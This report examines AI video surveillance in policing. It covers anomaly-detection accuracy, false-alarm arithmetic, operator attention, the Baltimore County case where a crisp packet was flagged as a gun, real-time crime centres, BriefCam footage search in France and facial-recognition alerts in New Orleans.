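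The researchers tried 13 prompts, each with and without a list of the anomaly types in the test set. The table shows the best prompt for each set. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

| Test set | Anomaly types named? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | No | 100% | 4% | 0.09 |
| ShanghaiTech | Yes | 81% | 53% | 0.64 |
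| CHAD | No | 93% | 2% | 0.04 |
| CHAD | Yes | 90% | 34% | 0.48 |

Without the list, the model answered "normal" to almost everything. Other prompts did somewhat better, but none without the list scored above 0.29 on either dataset. Naming the types helped a lot, but it also turned the task back into looking for events defined in advance. Even with the list, the model missed nearly half of the abnormal clips on ShanghaiTech and two-thirds on CHAD. Neither longer prompts nor CHAD's sharper pictures reliably helped.

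Some events may have been missed because of how the dataset is labelled. ShanghaiTech labels a cyclist on a campus path as abnormal, but a general model is unlikely to flag one unless the prompt mentions cyclists. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite because it accepts video directly, but it is a small model from 2025, so its results are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

*RoMod* (2026) reports results for three newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, again without special training. Its method uses the probabilities behind the model's answer as an anomaly score, rather than a plain yes or no, which at least gives an agency a threshold to adjust. The AUC on UCF-Crime reached 75%. On XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes from films and online videos, average precision was between 71% and 77%, where guessing would give 24%. On computer-generated scenes,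 the AUC fell to between 57% and 59%. The newer models can clearly detect some unusual events without a list, but with an AUC of 75%, a random normal frame still outscores a random abnormal one a quarter of the time.

Training a model for the task helps a lot, at least on familiar kinds of footage. Borodin and colleagues compared small models on UCF-Crime, asking for one verdict per video. Before extra training, InternVL3-2B, a model with two billion parameters, found only 11% of the abnormal videos when the prompt included a short definition of what to look for. After about 40 hours of training on UCF-Crime's own training videos, it found 120 of the 140 abnormal videos (86% recall) with two false alarms (98% precision), for an F1 of 0.92. It took 2.8 seconds per video.

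The tendency to label videos "normal" also varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. With the same definition and no extra training, Gemma 3 found 98% of the abnormal videos, but more than a third of its alarms were false. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut InternVL3-2B's recall to below 1%. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached an F1 of 0.90 with a two-sentence prompt and no extra training, nearly matching the specially trained small model.

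A model that scores an F1 of 0.92 on this test may do worse on a street camera. About half of the test videos were abnormal. Two false alarms in at most 150 normal videos is also a high rate for a camera that produces thousands of clips a day. The model received up to 32 frames spread over the whole video, so it classified the video after the incident had ended, whereas a live alert has to come near the beginning. In videos shorter than a minute, the frames were two seconds apart, so a single punch could fall between them. Because UCF-Crime comes from public websites, the original training data for some of these models may have included the same videos.

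*VESSI* (2026) tested several models for false alerts by asking about each of 13 crimes, in three different wordings, on 50 normal videos, which makes 1,950 combinations per model. Every "yes" counted as a false alert. Qwen2.5-VL gave the fewest and InstructBLIP, an older model, the most. According to the paper, some of the flagged frames might still deserve an operator's attention because they showed something odd other than the crime in question.

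Little evidence comes from live cameras. Warnasooriya and colleagues ran software on five live feeds from a university in Bangkok. It used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to compare each person in view with four phrases, such as "A person falling down", and took the best match as the anomaly score. They report an AUC of 84% on seven recorded test videos from the same university, but no accuracy figures for the live feeds. Nobody seems to have published live accuracy figures for the strongest commercial models of late 2026 either, so it is unclear how well they would work on a city's cameras.

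### Unusual but harmless, dangerous but ordinary

Most rare events are harmless, a more basic problem that better models would not solve. Rashidi points out that the standard test sets label events that are statistically unusual, such as a bicycle on a walkway or a person running, rather than dangerous. Sultani and colleagues note that the abnormal events in one widely used pair of sets, Ped1 and Ped2, include wheelchairs on a walkway. A detector that scores well on that footage would alert the police whenever a wheelchair user went past. People who move, dress or behave differently from the majority would therefore attract more alerts without having done anything wrong.

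A model is just as likely to make the opposite mistake and miss crime because it is common. If people deal drugs or steal phones in front of a camera every evening, a model trained on its footage will learn to treat this as normal. This is a serious problem for police use, because crime is least unusual in the high-crime areas where police most want cameras.

Anomaly scores are a reasonable way to arrange the screens in a control room, since nobody has to treat an anomaly as a threat. A control room with 1,400 cameras per operator has to choose which pictures to show, and an unusual scene is probably a better choice than a random one. The operator can decide in a second or two that a wheelchair user is no concern of the police. An anomaly detector might also pick out the man with the rifle, or some other emergency that nobody thought to put on a list. The case is much weaker for alerts that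 interrupt an operator or send out a patrol, because an alert that means only that a scene differs from yesterday's gives no reason to think that anyone is in danger.

### Describing the event in words

A newer answer to the objection is to let users describe what they want flagged. In *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision* (2025), whether a frame is abnormal depends on both the video and a written definition, which the user can widen to catch something new or narrow to stop unneeded alerts. An operator could exclude wheelchairs and cyclists, and ask for alerts about people climbing over a fence. If this worked, it would greatly weaken the objection, because the software would no longer treat every unusual event as alarming.

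Song and Lee tested whether detectors follow such definitions and found that many largely ignore them, which they call definition blindness. Their clearest example is LaGoVAD, the language-guided detector. On XD-Violence, the full model had an AUC of 85.9%, while a part of it that never receives the definition had 84.7%.

Earlier tests had missed this because of how they calculated the AUC. If a user asks for shootings, the detector should score shootings above normal frames and also above other abnormal events, such as explosions. The usual figure mixes the two comparisons:

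```
AUC = n × (AUC against normal frames)
      + (1 − n) × (AUC against other abnormal frames)

n = normal frames as a share of all frames
    that the user did not ask for
```

In the test on UCF-Crime, 96.4% of the comparison frames were normal (n = 0.964). LaGoVAD had an AUC of 80.8% against normal frames and 49.9% against other abnormal ones, which is no better than guessing. The combined AUC was still 79.7% (0.964 × 80.8 + 0.036 × 49.9).

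Song and Lee therefore left out the normal frames and measured only how well each detector separates the described event from other abnormal events. Random guessing would again score 50%. DeCoS is their own method, and MSAD is another surveillance test set.

| Detector | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 45.2% | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 64.9% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
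| DeCoS | 76.1% | 87.1% | 78.3% |

The general multimodal models follow the description to some extent. But in 43 real videos that each contained at least two kinds of event, giving Qwen3-VL or InternVL3 the right description instead of a wrong one made the ranking slightly worse. The sample is small, and larger models may well do better than the small ones tested.

DeCoS measures how well a scene matches the user's description, then subtracts its average match with a set of competing descriptions. A chaotic scene that fits all the descriptions equally therefore gains no score. On the 43 real videos, the right description improved DeCoS's AUC by 36 percentage points. The method also performed fairly well when the researchers replaced an event's name with a description of what it looks like.

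DeCoS then multiplies the result by a general anomaly score from a detector that never receives the description. An event that this detector rates as normal will therefore score close to zero, whatever the user has written. The user can choose among things that already look abnormal, but could not easily search for something that looks ordinary, such as a lost child walking calmly along a platform. The tests used only descriptions of events from the existing test sets, and Song and Lee do not claim that the method works for every request an operator might type.

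Someone still has to decide which events the system should look for. Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, observe that the makers of anomaly test sets had not consulted public safety professionals about which events to include. The team drew up candidates from 13,234 campus crime records and ten video datasets, then asked five police officers which ones mattered. This produced a list of 38 events visible on camera. The team used the list to write prompts for a multimodal model that analyses video from patrol robots. The model's F1 score was 15% better than Gemini 2.0's, with most of the gain at night. Actors had staged the events, so the model may do worse on real ones. Officers who tried the system said it saved them work, but they worried about false alarms and privacy.

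Written definitions thus bring back the list, so the software again cannot catch events that nobody foresaw. Users can change the list in seconds without retraining anything, but this also removes a safeguard. France needed a decree to settle which eight events its software could report. With a text box, an operator could add "people begging" or "young men standing around" in the middle of a shift without having to tell anyone.

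## From alert to response: thresholds, false alarms and operators

An alert usually passes through several people before a patrol sets off. Suppose the software alerts an operator to someone on a railway track. The operator watches the clip, switches to the live view and perhaps a neighbouring camera, then dismisses the alert or escalates it to a supervisor or dispatcher. The dispatcher decides how urgent it is, sends whoever is free and close enough, and tells them what to expect. Finally, somebody records the outcome, usually by choosing a label such as "false alarm" or "patrol sent". Agencies calculate precision from these labels, so careless labelling makes the figures unreliable.

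Jones (2020), who heads a company that monitors cameras remotely, points out that a camera operator, unlike someone answering an emergency call, has nobody to ask for more detail. The operator must judge from the picture what is relevant, and that judgement can determine how many police or guards go to the scene.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Precision depends on the base rate (how often the event occurs in the footage) as well as on the software. Divide a day's video into one-minute clips, and let b be the share of clips that show a real event. Let r be recall, and let f be the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of uneventful clips that trigger an alert. True alerts then come from r × b of all clips, and false alerts from f × (1 − b), so:

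```
precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))
```

Suppose a city has 500 cameras, two real incidents a day and one false alarm per camera per day. Suppose also that recall is 90% and each incident appears in a single clip from one camera.

```
clips per day = 500 × 1,440     = 720,000
b             = 2 / 720,000     = 0.00028%
f             = 500 / 719,998   = 0.069%
true alerts   = 0.9 × 2         = 1.8 a day
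false alerts  = 500 × 1         = 500 a day
precision     = 1.8 / 501.8     = 0.36%
```

Only one alert in 279 is real, although the software classifies 99.93% of uneventful clips correctly. For half of the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to fall to 1.8 a day, or one per camera every nine months.

The same software would have much higher precision in a place with more incidents. If it detected 90 out of 100 incidents a day and raised the same 500 false alarms, its precision would be 90 / 590, or 15%. A precision figure from a vendor's test is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how many real events the test contained.

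### What a higher threshold costs

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but the software then misses more incidents. The table below uses invented recall figures and false-alarm rates for the same city, which has 730 incidents a year. The last column assumes each alert takes one minute to check.

| Threshold | False alarms a day | Recall | True alerts a day | Precision | Incidents missed a year | Checking time a day |
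|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.36% | 73 | 8 h 22 min |
| Medium | 50 | 70% | 1.4 | 2.7% | 219 | 51 min |
| High | 5 | 40% | 0.8 | 14% | 438 | 6 min |

A useful way to choose a threshold is to count the false alarms added for each extra incident found. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one finds 0.6 more incidents a day and adds 45 false alarms, or 75 per extra incident, which take just over an hour to check. Moving from medium to low finds another 0.4 but adds 450 false alarms, or 1,125 per extra incident, which take almost 19 hours. An hour of checking is reasonable to find a person on a railway track, but 19 hours is hard to justify for someone walking the wrong way through a gate.

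Operational false positives add to the load, and a higher threshold may do little to reduce them. Suppose 100 of the cameras overlook closed areas, and cleaners or maintenance workers enter each area twice a day. The workers are plainly visible, so they score well above any sensible threshold and trigger 200 more alerts a day, all technically correct. At the medium threshold, the operators' load rises from about 51 alerts a day to 251, and the useful share falls from 2.7% to 0.6%. RATP had this problem in Paris, where most intrusion alerts were correct but hardly any mattered. An agency can switch the rule off during cleaning hours, which leaves the area unprotected then, or give the operators a list of who is working where.

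### How long people can watch a screen

A popular argument for automated alerts is that people watching screens miss up to 95% of activity after about 20 minutes. Security Buyer's *Editor's view* makes a similar claim, that operators fail to absorb over 90% of information after 20 minutes, and credits "research published several years ago" without naming the researchers or the study. Neither figure seems to be traceable to an experiment, so agencies should not base staffing decisions on them.

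Measured performance in CCTV monitoring is poor, but not extremely so. In *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* (Donald and Donald, 2014), 42 CCTV operators and 31 novices watched security footage from heavy industry for 90 minutes. Their attention fluctuated during the task, and they differed in how they managed it. *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, 2015) reports that what appears to be the same group of 73 detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.

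Operators who did general surveillance at work and novices got worse as the task went on, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Specialists kept up their performance for the first hour and then improved.

These results are hard to reconcile with the popular claim. Someone who noticed every event for 20 minutes and only 10% of events for the remaining 70 would detect 30% of evenly spread events, well below the 50% that Donald found. But 50% is still low for people who had been told to watch. A real shift also lasts much longer than 90 minutes and may contain no incident at all.

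The number of cameras per operator matters too. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, found that most of the literature gives a limit of 16 live images per operator, depending on how complex the task is. Some research suggests that the chance of detecting an incident drops substantially above 100 cameras per operator. The 500-camera city would need five operators on duty at all times to stay within the 100-camera limit. Schreibers and colleagues also recommend frequent breaks. They found the available guidance disappointing, so both numbers are best treated as rules of thumb.

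Operators do not spread their attention evenly across screens, so adding more does not solve the problem. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a study in which trained operators spent more time on a single feed of their choice than on a display of many scenes. An alert can help by showing operators a feed they would not have chosen.

Alerts may also narrow what operators notice. *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision* (2018) describes people who concentrate so hard on finding one type of activity that they miss other significant events, even bizarre ones. An operator checking intrusion alerts could overlook a fight in the same picture.

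### Ignored alerts and trusted mistakes

People who receive too many useless alerts tend to stop responding even to real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. IFSEC Global reports that in a trial of AI video surveillance in care homes, staff were not responding to some true alerts because there had been so many false ones. The SecuritySA column *The consequences of false alerts* describes control rooms where the system issued several alarms a second. Staff switched such systems off or put them in a corner where they would not disturb anyone. At one site, the operator had to log every false alarm and spent nearly the whole shift doing so. In Cannes, police never got to almost a third of the alarms during the film festival.

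These are accounts from practice rather than controlled experiments, so they do not establish how many false alarms people can tolerate. But the effect on the whole system is easy to calculate, because an incident gets a response only if the software detects it and the operator believes the alert:

```
recall of the whole system = recall of the software
                             × share of real alerts the operator confirms
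```

Suppose operators at the low threshold get so used to false alarms that they dismiss a third of the real alerts. The whole system's recall is then 0.9 × 0.67, or 60%. At the medium threshold, with a tenth as many false alarms, they might confirm 95% of the real alerts, which gives 0.7 × 0.95, or 67%. In this example, the low threshold finds fewer incidents and takes ten times as much work.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In simulated cockpit experiments, people missed faults that a computer had not flagged and followed its advice when their instruments contradicted it. Comparable experiments with CCTV operators are hard to find, so the size of the effect in control rooms is unknown.

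Even a slight bias toward accepting alarms would matter because so many of them are false. If operators in the 500-camera city wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms at the low threshold, they send out patrols needlessly ten times a day. Real incidents account for at most 1.8 dispatches a day, so about 85% of all dispatches are mistakes.

Whether operators are more likely to wrongly dismiss alerts or wrongly pass them on probably depends on the type of event. An operator loses little by dismissing the fortieth suitcase alert of the day. Dismissing an alert about a real gun could lead to deaths, so an operator with an unclear picture has good reason to pass it on. That may be a sensible decision rather than bias, but it shifts the risk to whoever the police find at the scene.

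Written explanations from a multimodal model might help operators or make them too trusting. Zhou and colleagues interviewed public safety professionals, who said such explanations gave them more confidence. Interviews cannot establish whether that confidence was justified, and a fluent explanation could make a false alert more persuasive. An agency could test for both problems by adding staged incidents and known false alarms to the queue and hiding the software's score or explanation from some operators.

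### The Baltimore County case

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice when gun-detection software flagged him. The school district had installed the software, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, in all its schools by spring 2024.

The alert went through two human checks. Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's own staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them on. Trained staff in the district's safety office then validate or cancel each alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

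The times below come from that update. The other details come from Matthews and from The Baltimore Banner, which reported on a later inquiry by Maryland's inspector general for education.

| Time | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert. Five people in the school system and ten in the police department received it. | The software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a later lawsuit. Omnilert's reviewers had not stopped the alert. |
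| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it. | All three knew there was no threat. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. | The principal had not noticed the cancellation. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived. | The police were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". |

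Allen had put the empty packet in his pocket by the time the police arrived. ABC 17 News reports that he told a local television station he had wondered whether he was about to die. According to the lawsuit, officers also handcuffed and searched three of his friends.

The second human check worked within two minutes, but armed officers still came. The police department's representative had helped to cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it. The principal was still able to start a new report, and nobody matched it with the cancelled alert before officers drew their guns.

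The inspector general's staff found that the way people received the alerts partly explained what happened. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video on a phone and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in could cause someone to miss the separate cancellation message. The principal told investigators that they noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had cleared the school grounds. The lawsuit is more critical of the principal's actions, alleging that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer without checking whether the alert was still active.

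Accounts of what triggered the software also differ. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. Allen said he was holding the bag in two hands with one finger out. The inspector general's report attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of his hand, and Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed.

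Allen is Black, and his family suspects that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", reasoning that it analyses moving objects and does not consider race or gender. But such software can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and only a comparison of error rates would reveal this. The finding also leaves open the family's other question, whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

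According to the inquiry, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. This means that fewer than one in 2,500 of the original detections led to a police notification.

The lawsuit presents the last figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this goes further than the inspector general did, because some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a replica gun may be a false positive for the staff who respond to it, but it is hardly an object-detection error. Still, school staff had to reject more than 99 alerts for every one that justified telling the police, the kind of workload that causes alert fatigue.

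Omnilert and the school district both said at first that the technology had worked as intended, and the superintendent defended it. The software did flag an object for people to check, but this is a weak defence because a school buys the whole process, and that process ended with officers pointing guns at an unarmed teenager. Eight days after the incident, the district and the police promised to remind staff and school police officers of the procedures. The district retrained administrators and police in November. It also accepted the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended the original training, because nobody supplied attendance records.

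On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports their allegation that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They want damages and an order barring the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures. Omnilert said it was looking into the lawsuit and was "truly sorry" for the fear the incident had caused the students and their families (Bot Mutiny, *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag*, 2026). No court has yet tested the claims.

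Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged missed detection. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the software was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and a visible weapon. A higher alert threshold might prevent false alarms like the one involving Allen, but it would make misses like the one alleged in Nashville more likely.

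### What a meaningful human check requires

Operators need enough time to check each alert. An eye-tracking study by researchers from Nottingham Trent University and Bristol found that operators may wait about two seconds before judging a suspicious event, according to the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*. The pause lets them take in more of the scene. Finding the right camera, replaying the clip and looking at the live picture take much longer.

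Small changes in checking time can have a large effect on delays. If alerts arrive at random, checking times vary and one operator handles everything, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

```
u    = alerts per minute × minutes per check
wait = minutes per check × u / (1 − u)
```

At the low threshold, the 500-camera city has 501.8 alerts a day, or 0.35 a minute. If each check takes one minute, the average wait is about 32 seconds. If it takes two minutes, the wait is 4.6 minutes. If it takes three, a day's alerts take more than 24 hours to check, and the queue grows without limit. In practice, alerts tend to bunch on busy evenings, so waits would be longer when an incident is more likely. Unless the agency adds staff or raises the threshold, operators can keep up only by checking less carefully.

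The operator also needs to see what triggered the alert, the seconds before it and the live picture. A box around the object makes it faster to find but may also encourage the operator to see a gun because the software has labelled one. The software could play the clip without the box first and add it on request. Baltimore County's experience suggests that the alert's current status should appear on the same screen as the image, however far someone zooms in.

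Reviewers must have the authority to dismiss an alert, and a dismissal must reach everyone who might act on it. In Baltimore County, the safety staff could cancel the alert, but the principal could still restart the response. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, proposes on *Omnilert*, its website about the case, that every cancellation be logged automatically in the police dispatch system. Dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. Nobody could override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed.

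These proposals are sensible and would probably have prevented the Kenwood incident. Requiring agreement could cause a dangerous delay if the reviewers missed a real gun, so a school would need a way to reach them within seconds. A principal who can see a gunman should still call the police at once.

Somebody must also be close enough to act on a confirmed alert, as the Comité d'évaluation found in France. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. If the reviewers had confirmed a real gun at 7:06 and the police response had taken just as long, officers would have arrived eight minutes after the alert. A school can lock its doors and move students away in that time, but someone being attacked on a street corner needs a patrol that is already nearby.

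## Real-time crime centres: joined feeds and searchable footage

In Baltimore County, nobody connected the principal's call with the alert that a police representative had already helped to cancel. Real-time crime centres are supposed to make such connections. Their analysts see emergency calls, camera feeds and sensor alerts together during an incident, and tell officers on their way what to expect.

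The idea of a real-time crime centre began in New York City in 2005, according to *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a guide for American police forces by the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, estimates that over 150 agencies now have a centre, while the centres' own association estimates over 300. The smallest centres have one or two staff and open on some days of the week. Under the association's standards, the largest need 49 people and run 20 to 24 hours a day.

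### What the map joins

A centre's software puts most of its sources on one map of the city:

| Source | What analysts get from it |
|---|---|
| Emergency calls | The address and type of incident. Some centres also listen to calls live and see where the caller's phone is. |
| Patrol cars | The position of each marked car |
| City cameras | Live and recorded video |
| Private cameras | Live video from businesses that have agreed to share it |
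| Body and dashboard cameras | The view from officers already at the scene |
| Number-plate readers | The plate, place and time of each passing vehicle |
| Gunshot sensors | An estimate of where a shot came from |
| Drones | A view from above, which can arrive before a patrol does |

Fusus, which the American police supplier Axon bought in 2024, is one of the leading programs for this. It runs in the cloud and works with cameras from any manufacturer. When a department's gunshot sensors detect a shot, Fusus can mark the place on the map and switch on every camera within a set distance.

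NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024, and that Axon says the number has more than doubled since. Even 250 agencies would be under 2% of America's nearly 18,000 forces, though the users include large forces such as Oklahoma City's. Flock, a rival better known for its plate readers, says more than 3,000 agencies use its equivalent software. That is about ten times the number of real-time crime centres, so many forces presumably use such software without a dedicated control room.

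In Washington, DC, residents can register their private cameras, which tells police where footage might exist but gives them no access to it. Companies can also connect their cameras to the centre for live viewing. In both cases the owner decides whether to take part, and people who walk past the camera have no say.

Joining camera feeds in one system can slow operators down. Police in Modesto, California, found that their integration software added six seconds each time they adjusted a camera's view. A car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time, far enough to leave the picture. Once staff had learned where the cameras were, they found it faster to switch between the separate systems by hand.

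### A shooting at a petrol station, minute by minute

The incident below is invented, but every tool in it is one that American centres use.

| Time | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00:05 | Sensors pick up a bang. Software classifies it as gunfire and estimates the location. | AI |
| 21:00:10 | The map marks the spot and opens the nearest cameras. | A fixed rule |
| 21:00:45 | A driver calls the emergency number. An analyst listens in and hears that a gunman has shot someone and left. | People |
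| 21:01 | The dispatcher sends an ambulance and the two closest patrols. | Person |
| 21:02 | The analyst opens the petrol station's own camera, rewinds it and sees the gunman drive off east in a red truck. | Person |
| 21:04 | The analyst sends the gunman's picture to the officers' phones and tells them that he has gone. | Person |
| 21:05 | A search for red trucks heading east returns nine clips from city cameras. | AI |
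| 21:07 | The analyst picks the clip that best matches the truck at the petrol station. | Person |
| 21:08 | A plate reader beside that camera photographed the same truck, and its software has already read the plate. | AI |
| 21:09 | The analyst looks up the owner and adds the plate to the list of wanted vehicles. | Person |
| 21:16 | Another reader detects the plate and alerts the centre and the patrol cars. | AI |
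| 21:18 | A drone pilot finds the truck behind a block of flats, with a man standing next to it. | Person |
| 21:20 | Officers compare the man with the picture and decide whether to stop him. | People |

Without a connection to the petrol station's camera, the step at 21:02 could take hours. Shane Smith, who runs the centre in DeKalb County, Georgia, says in StateTech's *How Real-Time Crime Centers Draw on Video Surveillance* (2026) that officers would have to wait for an owner or manager to come and open the system.

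A serious mistake is most likely at 21:07. If the analyst picks the wrong red truck, the plate readers and the drone will accurately find that truck, and each match will look like confirmation, although it shows only that this is the truck the analyst chose. The alert at 21:16 also goes straight to patrol cars, as alerts from plate readers and gunshot sensors often can, so officers may act on it before anyone in the centre has looked at it.

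Much of a real-time crime centre's work is routine. The centre in Ogden, Utah, handled about 5,000 requests in 2023, or 14 a day, mostly for background checks and other routine information. A busy centre may have nobody free when a shooting happens.

### Searching recorded footage

The search at 21:05 is fast because the software has done most of the work in advance. It runs a detector and a tracker over the video, much as live event detection does, and saves a line of text for each person or vehicle that passes. The results might look like this:

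```
camera 114 | 21:02:52 | truck  | red                  | heading east
camera 114 | 21:02:55 | person | blue coat, backpack  | heading north
camera 131 | 21:03:40 | truck  | white                | heading east
```

An investigator looking for red trucks heading east then needs to search only the text, and each line links back to the original video. Duthe, Girault and colleagues (2024), in *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo*, an inspection report for the French interior ministry, describe how investigators do this with BriefCam. They can combine criteria such as colour, clothing, headgear, a bag or mask, and direction of travel. The program can also condense all the movement in a long recording into a few minutes by showing people who passed at different times in the same picture, each with a time stamp.

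Such searches return many people who have nothing to do with the crime. Suppose 200 cameras each film 300 people an hour. After two hours the index has 120,000 entries. If one person in 1,000 is wearing a red jacket and carrying a backpack, the search returns about 120 clips, and an investigator has to look at them all. The right person may still be missing, because a red jacket can look brown under a street lamp. BriefCam also has trouble detecting movement in footage from cameras that turn, which French towns increasingly install.

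Newer systems accept a description in ordinary words. The usual method resembles CLIP, the model that the Bangkok system used to compare people with phrases. One part of the model turns each stored picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and another turns the typed description into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures has made the two lists similar when the words fit the picture. The software then ranks the pictures by a standard measure:

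```
similarity = (a1 × b1 + a2 × b2 + ...) / (|a| × |b|)

a = numbers for the picture      |a| = square root of (a1² + a2² + ...)
b = numbers for the description  |b| = square root of (b1² + b2² + ...)
```

A ranked search always returns a top result, even if nobody in the footage fits the description, so an investigator in a hurry may settle for the closest match. As with live alerts, free text also removes the safeguard of a fixed list of search criteria. The French forces' version of BriefCam offers only the criteria its maker built in, but a text box would accept "man with a protest sign" as well as "red truck".

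### From finding a clip to retracing a day

An investigator who finds a man in a red jacket on one camera can search footage from neighbouring cameras for the same jacket, then put the clips in chronological order. This creates a record of where he came from, whom he met and where he went. A more expensive version of BriefCam, which the French forces did not buy, can retrace a selected person's path across an area.

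Police can search footage for a person without using facial recognition. Veritone, an American company, sells a tool called Track that finds people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*. It works on people whose faces are hidden, and most laws on biometric identification do not cover it.

Police can use number plates to link sightings from different weeks, whereas clothes help them follow someone for a day at most, since people change them. The American guide for crime centres explains that if number plate readers keep recording a car near one address, its driver probably visits often. This helps to find a fugitive, but it would equally reveal an affair or regular visits to a clinic.

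A live alert soon loses its value if nobody acts on it, but police can search an index of footage and plate records for as long as the agency stores them. The index covers everyone who passed the cameras, before anyone knew who would be of interest. Limits on live analysis, like those in the French Olympics law, therefore do little to restrict what police can reconstruct afterwards.

### How much French police used it

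France has unusually detailed figures on actual use. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the national police had been using BriefCam unlawfully since 2015, and the interior ministry asked three inspectorates to investigate. Duthe and colleagues found that investigators praised the tool but seldom used it.

The national police and the gendarmerie, a military force that polices mainly rural areas, had spent about €1.3 million on 71 software licences, of which 57 still worked. The police reported 177 uses between 2015 and 2023, about 20 a year for the whole force. One unit in Toulouse accounted for 31% of them, and seven of the 18 police services with the software had used it once or never. The gendarmerie reported 386 uses in 2022 and 2023, about five a year for each unit that had it. These counts rely mostly on officers' memories, because the program deletes its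 logs after a year.

The inspectors found that the figures were low because most detectives had never heard of the software, nobody had organised training, and those who wanted to use it had to carry their video to the office that had the licence. Investigators did need such software. After the terrorist Mohamed Merah's murders in 2012, one investigator spent a year and a half watching 10,000 hours of video. When a girl named Lina disappeared in 2023, three investigators watched footage for three days, and one investigator then continued for seven weeks.

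The ministry also took eight years to decide how to classify BriefCam legally. It finally placed it among programs that need a magistrate's authorisation in each case and a mention in the case file. Until then, investigators had neither asked for that authorisation nor mentioned BriefCam in their files, so a defendant would have had no way to know that software had selected the footage or to ask what it had missed.

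The inspectors nevertheless called such software indispensable and credited BriefCam with helping to solve several cases, some of them serious. The ministry was already developing a replacement, Système V, for every unit that investigates crime, including everyday offences.

### The private network in New Orleans

New Orleans has its own crime centre, part of a $40 million safety plan whose first cameras appeared in 2017, according to The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched*. But its police got live facial recognition from Project NOLA, a non-profit that the former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. Project NOLA collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, whose owners pay a fee. About 200 of the cameras can recognise faces. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) places them mainly in the French Quarter and two nearby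 districts.

NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that the cameras are used to look for about 250 people. Some are wanted by police agencies, and Lagarde chose others himself because they seemed to be involved in serious crime. On busy days the software sends his staff hundreds of matches.

Until April 2025, matches also went to police officers who had installed Project NOLA's app. Alerts gave the name and current location of a possible match, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Officers would look the person up and then try to make an arrest. The Marshall Project reports dozens of arrests since 2023. Neither Project NOLA nor the police seem to have published how many matches were wrong.

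A 2022 city ordinance had limited police use of facial recognition to investigations of certain violent crimes, with trained examiners at a state facility overseeing it. In *Project Dystopia*, written for a privacy group, Agaro (2025) calls the alerts a clear violation of the ordinance. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, disagrees. In the group's *Face Value*, he points to a provision that lets police use facial recognition if they neither requested it nor control the system. That exception would plainly cover a tip from a shopkeeper, but it is harder to apply to officers who had installed an app to receive alerts.

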